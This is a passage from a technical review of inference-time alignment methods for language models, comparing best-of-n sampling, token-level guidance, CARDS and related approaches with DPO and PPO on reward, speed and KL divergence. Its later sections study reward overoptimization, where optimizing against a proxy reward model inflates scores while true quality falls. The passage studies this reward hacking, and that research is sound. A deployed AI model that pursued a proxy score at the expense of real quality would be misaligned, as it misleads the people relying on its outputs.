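Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, every prefix of the best response scores at least as high as any other prefix. Scoring a prefix by the average value of its completions doesn't guarantee this, because a prefix that can lead to the best response may also lead to many poor ones.

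The maximum ignores how unlikely the best ending may be. In the paper-acceptance example, "Probably" would have a value of 2 because "Probably yes" has a reward of 2. At λ = 1, guidance would open with "Probably" 86% of the time and answer "Probably not" 22% of the time, compared with 71% and 18% under the tilted distribution. FaRMA therefore chooses riskier tokens than an average-based scorer would, and some of them lead to bad answers.

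The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B for summaries and Pythia 2.8B for HH dialogue, with scorers the same size as the base model. The older guided methods scored 10 candidates separately at each step. A separate reward model evaluated 100 summaries and 50 dialogue replies. The times below are calculated from the reported totals.

| Method | Reward, summaries | Seconds per summary | Reward, dialogue | Seconds per reply |
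|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 | 1 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 19 | 1.41 | 31 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 19 | 1.63 | 37 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 17 | 1.24 | 32 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 3 | 1.80 | 6 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 1 | 1.73 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 1 | 1.92 | 2 |

FaRMA was five to six times as fast as the other guided methods and earned a higher reward. Its lead in reward is fairly convincing on summaries, but on dialogue, where the standard errors are close to 0.2, its lead over PARGS could be due to chance. Using a scorer half the size of the base model cut the time per reply to about 4 seconds, but the dialogue reward fell to 1.41.

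FaRMA only matched DPO and PPO in quality, while taking more than twice as long per response. At equal compute per query, these results therefore favor fine-tuning for a developer who has already done the training.

Rashid and colleagues didn't test FaRMA against best-of-n. FaRMA takes two base passes per token, which is less compute than best-of-2 uses with a reward model as large as the base model, and about the same as it uses with a very small one. FaRMA would probably beat best-of-2, which is a weak baseline, but this simple test could establish that token-level guidance is the better use of a small compute budget.

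### Cheaper selection

Best-of-n also wastes compute by finishing responses that looked poor from the start. Speculative rejection, a technique from 2024, drops low-scoring candidates during generation. Suppose the base model starts 64 responses of 128 tokens and the software discards the lower-scoring half after every 32 tokens. The four stages contain 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates, so the base model generates 3,840 tokens, the same number as best-of-30. If the early scores ranked the responses perfectly, the result would be the same as best-of-64 with less than half as many tokens generated.

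Quamar and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.51 between the reward of the first 32 tokens and the reward of the finished response, though it rose to 0.97 after 96 tokens. Early pruning will therefore discard some responses that would have finished well. Their decaying schedule can use the same numbers of candidates as speculative rejection, but it commits to a single opening and draws new continuations from it, while speculative rejection keeps several of the original responses. A mistake in the first block therefore does more harm under the decaying schedule.

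Cascade reward sampling (CARDS) combines selection with early stopping. It divides the response into segments at points where the base model is uncertain, scores each segment with a reward model, and redraws it until the score is acceptable. In Rashid and colleagues' summarization test, CARDS averaged 305 base-model calls and 33 reward-model calls per summary, while ARGS averaged about 60 and about 600. CARDS took 10 seconds per summary, about half as long as ARGS, and got a higher reward (1.73 compared with 1.46). On dialogue, it took 24 seconds, compared with 31 for ARGS, and its reward of 1.92 equaled PPO's.

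The user can get more reward from CARDS by raising the threshold that a segment has to meet. In their main tests, Rashid and colleagues set this threshold to the average reward of the DPO model, then tried other values.

| Task | Threshold | Reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2.08 | 1.73 | 10 |
| Summaries | 4.25 | 2.16 | 27 |
| Summaries | 8.5 | 2.60 | 47 |
| Dialogue | 1.73 | 1.92 | 24 |
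| Dialogue | 4.25 | 2.81 | 60 |
| Dialogue | 8.5 | 2.41 | 132 |

At its best settings, CARDS achieved higher reward than FaRMA, DPO or PPO, but it took 25 to 40 times as long as the base model. On dialogue, the strictest threshold took more than twice as long as the middle one and produced lower reward. FaRMA therefore does better than CARDS when the user can wait only a few seconds, and CARDS does better when time matters little.

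Rashid and colleagues left out best-of-n because earlier work had found that CARDS earned a higher reward with less compute. That finding doesn't establish how best-of-n would have done in their comparison. On summaries, CARDS generated about as many tokens as best-of-5 would have, and best-of-5 can generate its five responses in parallel.

### Time and memory

The number of operations a method uses is a poor predictor of how long it takes. Generating text on a GPU is slow largely because the GPU has to load the model's weights from memory at every step, but a single load can serve many responses at once. On hardware with spare capacity, the base model can therefore write 10 or 20 responses in little more time than one, and best-of-n then adds only one round of scoring at the end.

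At each step of guided decoding, the base model proposes candidates and the scorer rates them, and the next step can't begin until both have finished. The scorer can process all k candidates in one batch, which is much faster than handling them one by one. In Rashid and colleagues' summarization test, every guided method took between 26 and 30 milliseconds per model call, whether it made 107 calls per summary or 657. This suggests that the older methods scored their candidates one at a time. If so, batching could give them much of FaRMA's speedup, but it wouldn't reduce the number of operations, so FaRMA would still need fewer. A scorer like FaRMA's also takes only the text so far as input, not the list of candidates, so it can run on a second GPU at the same time as the base model.

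Lin and Zhang's timings, in which ARGS was mostly slower than best-of-64, show how large the gap between operations and time can be.

Parallel sampling needs memory because each response has its own cache. For Llama 2 7B at 16-bit precision, the cache takes up about half a megabyte per token, so with 200-token responses, best-of-128 needs about 13 gigabytes for its caches and best-of-20 needs about 2. Guidance with a full-size scorer has to keep a second 7-billion-parameter model loaded, and that model's weights take up roughly as much memory as the best-of-128 caches.

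Whether to compare methods by delay or by operation count depends on the deployment. A single user with an idle GPU cares mostly about delay, and best-of-n finishes sooner, though guidance can show the first words immediately. A busy service has no idle capacity, so every extra sample takes the place of someone else's request. Operation count matters more in that case, which favors a fine-tuned model or guidance with a small scorer.

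## Is reward per unit of KL divergence a fair yardstick?

Much of the evidence for best-of-n, and some of that for guidance, comes from charts that plot reward or win rate against KL divergence. KL puts methods with different controls, such as n and guidance strength, on one scale. Mudgal and colleagues use KL as a proxy for lost abilities and for overoptimization, in which the reward score rises but the responses don't get better.

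Charts of reward against KL divergence compare methods fairly only if the KL values measure the same quantity for every method, and in several of the main studies they don't.

### Measured values and upper bounds

Mudgal and colleagues estimated KL from samples for token-level guidance, PPO, DPO and IPO. For best-of-n, they plotted an upper bound on KL instead. For blockwise selection, they multiplied that bound by the number of blocks, rounded up to a whole number. Blockwise selection that chooses among six continuations three times is therefore plotted at 2.88 nats, and best-of-50 at 2.93. These points are almost side by side on the chart, but their true KL values may be lower and may differ from each other.

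A loose bound moves a method's points to the right, so the method appears to diverge more for the same reward. This puts best-of-n and blockwise selection at a disadvantage. Best-of-n's lead over the fine-tuned models in these experiments therefore can't come from the bound, and using the exact KL could only widen that lead. A chart on which guidance or PPO beats best-of-n by a small margin is less reliable.

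For long responses, the bound is nearly exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that it exceeds the true KL by at most 2n(n − 1) times the chance that two draws from the base model are identical. For best-of-50, if two responses match once in a million pairs, the error is below 0.005 nats. For short answers, the bound can be far too high. If the base model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the bound is 2.93 nats for best-of-50 and keeps growing with n.

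The same theorem applies to each choice in blockwise selection. Suppose two draws of the next token agree 70% of the time. Then about one in 90,000 pairs of 32-token continuations match, and the bound for a choice among six is off by less than 0.001 nats. Pairs of eight-token continuations match 6% of the time, which is too often for the theorem to guarantee anything useful. Rounding up the number of blocks also loosens the bound. With 32-token blocks, a 65-token response counts as three full choices, even though the third covers only one token.

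Beirami and colleagues offer an estimator that corrects much of this. It is easy to compute from n and the base model's probability for the response that best-of-n returned. In the two-answer example with n = 50, it gives the correct 0.69 nats. The estimate never exceeds the usual formula's value, and they conjecture that on average it never falls below the true KL. They haven't proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests support it. Older charts lack this correction. For example, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the usual formula for best-of-n's KL and calculates PPO's separately.

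Even with exact values, the curves overlap only over a short range. Best-of-1,000 moves at most 5.9 nats from the base model. The 7B PPO model that Carleton and colleagues trained for helpfulness was 17.8 nats away, and best-of-n would need nearly 150 million samples to move that far.

### Per token or per response

Some researchers report KL for a whole response and others may report an average per token. The two are closely related, as Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, show with a standard identity:

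KL per response = sum over positions of the average KL at that position

The average at each position is over what the steered model has written so far. Averaging over the base model's texts gives a different quantity. In the paper-acceptance example, guidance at λ = 1 has a KL of 0.02 nats at the first word and 0.46 at the second, which exists only if the first is "Probably". The steered model opens with "Probably" 60% of the time, so its KL per response is 0.02 + 0.60 · 0.46, or about 0.30 nats. The base model opens that way 70% of the time, so using its texts would give 0.34. Dividing 0.30 by the average length of 1.6 words gives a little under 0.2 nats per word for the same model.

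This ambiguity affects one of the main studies in favor of guidance. Han and colleagues don't specify whether their KL values are per token or per response, and the unit determines which method stayed closer to the base model. Their KL charts leave out best-of-128 and have axes that end at 0.3 or 0.5, while the bound for best-of-128 is 3.86 nats per response. If the charted values are per response, best-of-128 moved almost eight times as far from the base model as the longer axis extends. If they are per token, best-of-128 would have a KL of only about 0.08 on a 50-token summary, and a guided model at 0.5 would be 25 nats from the base model.

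The win rates suggest that the KL values are per token. Even a method that knew the judge's preferences perfectly could beat the base model at most 72% of the time at 0.3 nats per response and 77% at 0.5 nats. The guided models in the study won 75% of comparisons on summaries, which requires at least 0.41 nats, and 80.3% on dialogue, which requires at least 0.63. They are unlikely to have come close to these limits, because GPT-4 was the judge and their value functions had learned from other ratings. But this is only an inference, because the reported win rates may come from stronger settings than the charts cover.

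Whether KL is measured per token or per response, guidance and PPO are plotted on the same axis, so comparing them is still informative if their responses are about equally long. If one method produces much longer responses, it can have lower KL per token but higher KL per response. The charts can't show whether guidance or best-of-n gets more reward per nat.

### Why average values miss the optimum

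Token-level guidance is also at a disadvantage on these charts because the prefix scorers in Mudgal et al. and Han et al. predict average rewards, and so undervalue risky openings. A smaller example than the paper-acceptance one isolates this effect.

Suppose a response can begin with token A or token B, and the base model picks each half the time. A always leads to a reward of 0.5, while B leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Because the average reward is 0.5 for both tokens, guidance leaves their probabilities unchanged and only raises the chance of the good ending at the next step after B. The tilted distribution also shifts probability from A to B, because only B can lead to a reward of 1.

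| Method | Chance of opening with B | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 0.500 | 0 |
| Tilted distribution, λ = 2 | 60.7% | 0.731 | 0.222 |
| Average-value guidance, λ = 2.61 | 50% | 0.716 | 0.222 |
| Average-value guidance, λ unlimited | 50% | 0.750 | 0.347 |
| Best-of-4 | 68.8% | 0.840 | 0.525 |

At 0.222 nats the loss is small, since guidance achieves 93% of the possible improvement over the base model. The loss becomes serious with stronger steering. Half of the responses from average-value guidance begin with A, so its average reward can't exceed 0.75, whereas best-of-4 reaches 0.84 and the tilted distribution approaches 1 as λ grows.

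The error comes from scoring partial responses as if the base model would write the rest. At λ = 2.61, guidance produces the good ending about 93% of the time after B, so opening with B is worth 0.93 on average, but the scorer still gives it 0.5. Carleton and colleagues' repeated training rounds are meant to reduce this error. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that plotting reward against the KL of whole responses favors PPO, DPO and IPO, which optimize that tradeoff directly, while their own method optimizes a tradeoff at each token. The objective, as well as the scorer's low accuracy, may therefore partly explain the modest results of token-level guidance on helpfulness.

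Using soft values removes this error. A soft value is the log of the average of exp(λ · reward) over the base model's possible endings, divided by λ. At λ = 2, the values before dividing by λ are 1 for A and log[(e² + 1)/2] = 1.43 for B. Adding these to the log-probabilities of the two tokens gives B a probability of 60.7%, exactly as in the tilted distribution.

*Q♯* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, builds a guidance method on this value. In reinforcement learning generally, the value of a state depends on the values of the states that may follow it, and training has to work backward through them. Language generation is simpler because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so the formula above gives the value directly from the rewards of finished responses, without using the network's own predictions as training targets.

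Q♯ trains its network to predict the whole distribution of future rewards. After B, the network should learn that rewards of 1 and 0 are equally likely. This distribution gives an average value of 0.5, or a soft value of 0.72 at λ = 2 and 0.93 at λ = 10 (divided by λ to match the scale of the reward). A network trained to output the soft value at one λ would be wrong at any other, so learning the distribution lets the user change the strength without retraining, as average values also do.

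Soft values are harder to estimate than average reward, though. Suppose one ending in 1,000 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. At λ = 10, the average of exp(λ · reward) is 23, and nearly all of it comes from the rare ending. A sample of 100 endings would miss that ending 90% of the time and give an estimate of 1. Average reward is less affected by this problem, which may be why it works acceptably in practice even though it is the wrong quantity to estimate.

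Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, quantify how much these errors matter. They bound the total variation distance between the steered output and the tilted distribution, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any event. The bound is

½ · e^(2B) · √(sum over steps of the mean squared error in the soft value)

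where B is the largest possible size of λ · reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, λ is 2 and a response has 100 tokens, the typical error at each step must be below about 0.004 before the bound rules anything out. It is a worst-case bound, and real errors may partly cancel. But the exponential factor means that the guarantee weakens very quickly with stronger steering.

The proposed method draws a possible next step from the base model, accepts it with a probability that depends on its soft value, and draws again if it rejects the step. To get exact samples, the acceptance rule has to allow for the highest possible value, so it rejects most proposals. The method therefore learns a cutoff for each unfinished sample and accepts anything above it. A lower cutoff reduces the number of draws but makes the output less accurate, and the user controls how often values may exceed the cutoff. Unlike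 best-of-n, which at least doubles the computation needed for sampling, this method can use only slightly more than ordinary generation.

The theory covers models that generate text token by token, but the experiments used diffusion models, which produce a sample by gradually refining noise or masked text. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the method matched best-of-n with a seventh of the queries to the base model. With LLaDA, a diffusion language model, it matched best-of-n with 20% to 40% fewer queries when the prompt was fixed. These results show that soft values can guide a sampler efficiently, but they don't establish how the method would compare with PPO or DPO on chat.

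### Whether KL tracks what users notice

Even a perfect measurement of KL could be a poor measure of harm. Gui and colleagues point out that models at the same KL can behave very differently, and they found large differences in response length that estimated KL did not reflect. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of ending its response at each token, so its responses average 100 tokens. Halving that chance doubles the average length but adds only 0.31 nats of KL, about half as much as best-of-4. Opening every response with a greeting that the base model uses once in 1,000 responses adds 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,000, yet most users would notice the doubled length more.

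Gui and colleagues also warn against optimizing an estimate of KL. A sample covers a tiny part of the space of possible responses, so the estimate can be wrong, and training may favor changes that the estimate misses. They see an advantage for best-of-n because it limits drift through the choice of n, without estimating KL.

Entesari and colleagues tested several ways of limiting drift. Their method changes a frozen model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which its last layer calculates the next-token probabilities. For each prompt, it starts with a zero vector at every position, samples a batch of responses, and adjusts the vectors to make high-reward responses more likely. To limit the effect on the token probabilities, it penalizes half the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, which is approximately the KL at one token when the changes are small. The search addresses the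 same question of how much reward a given amount of drift can produce, although it doesn't use a prefix scorer.

In the most detailed test, each method used a base model with 1.2 billion parameters to generate 256 responses to each of 100 prompts from a dataset of Reddit questions. AISP is an earlier steering method.

| Method | Best reward found | KL of the final steered model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
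| Steering, variance penalty | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Steering, no penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Steering, direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Steering, penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | not given |

The variance penalty cut the KL by more than two-thirds relative to unpenalized steering and slightly raised the reward. Penalizing KL directly did worse on both measures. Entesari and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they note that estimates of the full KL's gradient are noisy, which is consistent with Gui and colleagues' warning.

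This table pairs the reward of the best response found at any stage of the search with the KL of the steered model at the end, so its rows aren't points on a reward-KL curve. Entesari and colleagues also measured KL on text written by the base model, which gives a different value from the KL of complete responses. Both choices affect the comparison with best-of-256, which has a KL of at most 4.5 nats by the formula. Even the "minimally invasive" method appears to move about ten times as far from the base model for 0.7 points of reward. The same reward model directed the search and scored the results, so the extra reward may not reflect better answers.

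The study's other scores differ little despite these large differences in KL. In a larger test on 500 prompts with the same base model, the score for avoiding repetition was 0.72 with the variance penalty, 0.73 with AISP and 0.69 with best-of-256. The score for how closely the response relates to the prompt was 0.65, 0.66 and 0.67, respectively. Either hundreds of nats did little damage, or these measures are too crude to detect the damage. Entesari and colleagues caution that neither score establishes factual accuracy.

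KL is also a poor measure of how hard a method has optimized. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that PPO needed a far larger KL than best-of-n, both to improve and to start exploiting the reward model. Best-of-n stays close to the base model, and its KL grows roughly with log n. Each PPO update builds on earlier ones, and without a KL penalty, PPO's KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods can therefore be at very different stages of optimization at the same KL. They looked more alike when the researchers measured optimization by the reward model's score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes PPO's KL as much higher than best-of-n's.

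Some of PPO's extra KL may therefore come from changes that neither help nor harm users. This makes best-of-n's better curve weaker evidence that it preserves the model's abilities better, although the curve still shows that best-of-n gets more reward for a given KL divergence. The theory that places best-of-n near the optimum has a similar limit, because Yang and colleagues' equivalence result assumes access to the correct reward, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) points out.

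Measuring distance from the tilted distribution, as Madhow and colleagues do, would at least show how much of a method's drift from the base model is wasted. In the two-token example, the tilted distribution and average-value guidance are both 0.222 nats from the base model, but guidance is also 0.03 nats from the tilted distribution, which exactly accounts for its lost reward. However, if the reward or KL penalty is poorly chosen, a method could match the tilted distribution perfectly and still produce answers that users dislike.

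Testing abilities directly avoids most of these problems. For example, Han and colleagues compared DPO and guidance on medical questions at the same win rate, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that chat training had reduced accuracy in math. But these tests detect only the losses someone thinks to look for. KL can still show that a model has changed drastically in some other way, and researchers watch it during training partly because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

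## Does a higher reward score mean a better response?

The reward scores in these charts usually come from the reward model that the method was optimizing, which biases the comparison. Best-of-n picks the response that this model scores highest, and researchers often report that same score as the result. PPO and online DPO also have an advantage because they train on the model's scores. Standard DPO is at a disadvantage because it learns from preference pairs and doesn't use those scores.

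### How selection inflates a score

A reward model's score can be treated as the response's quality plus an error. In a simple model, the two are independent, and each follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of one point. A response can then score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so choosing the highest-scoring response selects for overrating as well as quality.

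| n | Average score of the chosen response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

Only half of best-of-64's reported gain is real. If DPO improved quality by 1.66 points without favoring the reward model's errors, it would score 1.66, and best-of-64 would appear twice as good even though their true quality was the same. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

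In this example, quality keeps rising with n. It would fall only if the reward model's errors were concentrated among the highest-scoring responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton) gives length as an illustration. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Suppose a reward model ranks 95% of responses perfectly, with quality rising from 0 to 0.95, but the 5% with the highest scores are worthless. Average quality is 0.45 for an ordinary response and 0.62 for best-of-4, but it falls to 0.39 for best-of-16 and 0.04 for best-of-64, even though the average score keeps rising.

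### A reward model in place of people

Observing this decline takes far more human ratings than researchers can afford. In 2022, Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

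The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell under both best-of-n and PPO, while the proxy reward continued to climb. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

PPO: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, a is the initial rate of improvement and b is the rate at which overoptimization reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

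In the formulas, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for PPO. By extrapolation, best-of-n would lose its entire gain at four times the KL of its peak, and PPO at about 7.4 times.

At equal proxy reward, PPO had a lower gold reward than best-of-n under light optimization, but with more optimization its gold reward reached a higher peak.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimizing against them reduced the gold reward less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A KL penalty let PPO reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold reward at that divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

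DPO can overoptimize too. It has no separate reward model whose errors it could exploit, but it can still learn misleading patterns from the preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures the quality of DPO and related methods by how often GPT-4 prefers their responses to human-written answers. The PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the tradeoff between win rate and KL but didn't prevent win rates from falling, and may have made the decline worse.

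*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) updated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers varied the number of preference comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy. This peak grew roughly in line with √log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, but M and √M fitted much worse. If the peak gain is proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 40%.

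Aouad and colleagues also reweighted the same finished responses to approximate the tilted distribution, and the peak grew with M in the same way. Reweighting is an idealized version of PPO, with no training errors. They trained no policy, so the result doesn't show that real PPO or guided decoding would behave the same way.

### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove that, as n grows, the true reward of best-of-n changes direction at most once. If so, a developer who finds a peak doesn't need to test larger values of n. They state this for any bounded true reward, but it can't hold for every pattern of errors. For example, if responses are good only if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, best-of-n returns a good response 40% of the time at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 50 and 99% at n = 5,000. It is reasonable to expect a single turning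 point when quality rises with the score and then falls, but developers should check this against data.

In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (October 2026), Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues showed the same kind of decline on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems whose answers software can check. They drew 512 responses to each of 1,319 test problems from three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and selected among them with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model trained on chat preferences. The score of the selected response rose with n for all three models, while accuracy peaked and then fell, so nobody could have found the best n from the scores alone.

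Even after calibration, a reward model that predicts accuracy for ordinary responses can overestimate it for selected ones. Schweisthal and colleagues used 3,500 other problems to convert reward scores into probabilities of a correct answer, then predicted the accuracy of best-of-256. The predictions were too high by 9.7 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, 2.9 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.8 for Qwen3.5 4B.

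The method needs a true rating for only one ordinary response per prompt. It weights each rating by how much more likely best-of-n is than ordinary sampling to return that response. This weight depends only on the response's rank among other samples. At n = 256, a response at the 99th percentile gets a weight of about 20, and a median response gets a weight close to zero. The method then uses the true ratings to correct the reward model's prediction.

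This removed nearly all of the bias, but few responses carry much weight at large n, so the estimates were imprecise. Even with almost 4,000 rated responses, the 95% confidence intervals at n = 256 were 22 to 36 points wide for this reward model. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the n with the highest lower confidence bound on its improvement, and using a single ordinary response if no bound is above zero. In the case where overoptimization was a particular risk, this rule made harmful choices less often than picking the n with the highest estimated accuracy.

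### Softening the selection

Soft best-of-n, which picks a response at random with probabilities that favor high scores, limits the pressure even when n is large. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* gives a bound for scores converted to percentiles between 0 and 1:

KL ≤ log( n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−λ)) )

As n grows, the bound approaches λ, so at λ = 2 the model can't move more than 2 nats, no matter how many responses it draws. The paper's analysis and experiments indicate that smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor.

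Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt, altering the scores so that quality fell as the score rose within the top few percent. With 5% of responses affected, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also tested learned reward models on 800 instructions, using a separate model trained on human preferences to measure true reward. Where true reward peaked and then declined, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ stayed at the peak. Where the learned reward model was misleading from the start, the best choice was λ = 0, which returns a base-model response.

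Smoothing doesn't necessarily beat a good choice of n. In the earlier example with worthless top scores, the tilted distribution at its best λ has an average quality of 0.59, far above best-of-64 but slightly below best-of-4. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, can set either n or λ, but it requires true rewards for a calibration set. A developer with such data could also tune ordinary best-of-n.

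*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2025) introduces MBR-BoN, which penalizes unusual responses instead. It adds to each response's reward a multiple of the response's average similarity to the other samples. If an odd response has a reward of 2.0 and a similarity of 0.3, and a typical one has a reward of 1.8 and a similarity of 0.7, equal weighting gives totals of 2.3 and 2.5, so the typical response is chosen. The similarity measure compares meanings, so "I will" and "I'll" count as almost the same, whereas KL treats them as unrelated strings. A KL-based penalty didn't improve on best-of-n in most of the paper's tests.

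MBR-BoN outperformed ordinary best-of-n in a wide range of settings on the AlpacaFarm and HH datasets, with up to 128 samples. DPO models trained on pairs chosen by MBR-BoN also did better than those trained on pairs chosen by best-of-n. However, Jinnai and colleagues used the gold reward model to set MBR-BoN's weight on similarity, and the best weight ranged from 0.05 to 20 across datasets and reward models. A fair comparison would use the same gold scores to choose n for best-of-n.

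Collecting new preferences is another remedy. Gao and colleagues calculate that if PPO covers the same distance d in k stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold reward is b · d · log k higher than with a single stage. At the distance where a single stage would peak, four stages would give 2.4 times the gain. This prediction comes from the fitted curve and assumes that a and b stay the same and that distances add up across stages.

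### Whether guidance overoptimizes sooner

No one seems to have directly tested whether token-level guidance exploits a reward model sooner or later than best-of-n at equal proxy reward. Gao and colleagues left steering with GeDi, an early form of guidance, for future work. The experiments by Khalaf and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues cover only methods that select among finished responses or reweight them.

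Guidance may fail sooner than best-of-n. Best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the base model, but with guidance, small changes to token probabilities can compound over hundreds of tokens and produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The prefix scorer also adds its own errors to the reward model's.

An average-value scorer, however, is less sensitive than best-of-n to rare scoring mistakes. If one ending in 1,000 has an undeserved high score, it barely raises the value of the opening that leads to it, whereas best-of-n will choose that ending whenever it is among the samples. Guidance with exact soft values would produce the tilted distribution, for which Aouad and colleagues found the same scaling as for best-of-n. Any large difference between guidance and best-of-n would therefore have to come from the approximations in practical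 methods.

The two-token example shows how the answer can depend on where the errors are. Responses that open with A always score 0.5, and those that open with B score either 1 or 0. Average-value guidance at full strength and the tilted distribution with λ = 2.2 both have an average score of 0.75, but guidance opens with A 50% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the tilted distribution.

| Where the reward model is wrong | True quality, guidance | True quality, tilted distribution |
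|---|---|---|
| The response that scores 1 is worth 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| The response that scores 0.5 is worth 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, similarly argues that distance from the base model can't be used to rank fine-tuning, selection and prompt revision by their exposure to reward hacking, because the behavior each method favors depends on where the scoring defect is.

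The closest published evidence is Lin and Zhang's MMLU-Pro test, in which extra search eventually hurt best-of-n but not gradient guidance. Lin and Zhang didn't compare the two methods at equal reward.

### Choosing a different evaluator

The main guidance experiments vary in how far they depend on the score being optimized.

| Study | Graded by the score it optimized? | Other evaluator |
|---|---|---|
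| Khanov and colleagues (ARGS) | Yes | GPT-4 |
| Carleton and colleagues (MAVIS) | Yes | Qwen 2.5 72B |
| Han and colleagues | In the KL charts | GPT-4 |
| Mudgal and colleagues | Only for response length | PaLM 2-L |
| Rashid and colleagues (FaRMA) | No | A separate reward model |
| Lin and Zhang | Only when varying the amount of search | Gemini 2.5 Pro and benchmark answers |
| Quamar and colleagues | No | GPT-4.1 |

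None of the evaluations in the table comes from human raters.

A held-out reward model, which the method didn't optimize, removes the inflation only if its errors are unrelated to those of the original. In the bell-curve example, best-of-64 has a true quality of 1.66 and a score of 3.31. A held-out model with independent errors would give it 1.66 on average. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the held-out model would give it 2.49 on average, and half of the inflation would remain. Reward models trained on similar data probably do share errors, and Gao and colleagues cite correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to human judgment.

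A held-out model can also disagree with the original for reasons other than overoptimization. Jinnai and colleagues compared three proxy reward models with Eurus, their gold standard, and found average rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40. If the scores follow a bell curve, a proxy and Eurus agree on which of two responses is better only about 61% to 64% of the time. A method's rank can therefore change with the evaluator, even if neither evaluator is especially close to human preferences. FaRMA's small lead over DPO on dialogue was measured with one held-out model, and a different one might reverse it.

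Language-model judges such as GPT-4 are less directly tied to the score being optimized, but they can favor a response for its position, length or style. Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first in 20% of comparisons and judges the rest correctly. A method whose responses are better 70% of the time would win 76% of comparisons if its response always came first and 66% if the order were random. Showing each pair in both orders removes the advantage of going first, but the remaining noise still moves the win rate closer to 50%.

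Length is harder to deal with because longer responses are sometimes better and because the methods affect length differently. DPO nearly doubled response length in Gui and colleagues' experiments, so a judge that favors long answers would have favored it over BoNBoN. Selection for helpfulness also lengthened responses in Mudgal and colleagues' tests. The bias therefore doesn't consistently help one family of methods, and a win rate is difficult to interpret without the average lengths. On style, the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. A judge with the same bias toward such answers as the reward model will confirm the inflated score.

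The choice of judge can change the size of an effect without changing the ranking. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat tests, two versions of GPT-4 gave online DPO win rates 20 points apart but ranked the five models in the same order. Judged win rates are therefore more useful for comparing methods within one experiment than between papers.

Human raters are the natural standard for chat, but they are inconsistent. Jinnai and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of about 25% in real preference data. If raters make independent mistakes at the same rate on every pair, each is wrong about 15% of the time, and a perfect judge would match a single rater on only 85% of pairs. Under the same assumptions, Mudgal and colleagues' reward model, which matched human choices on 71% of test pairs, would be right about 80% of the time.

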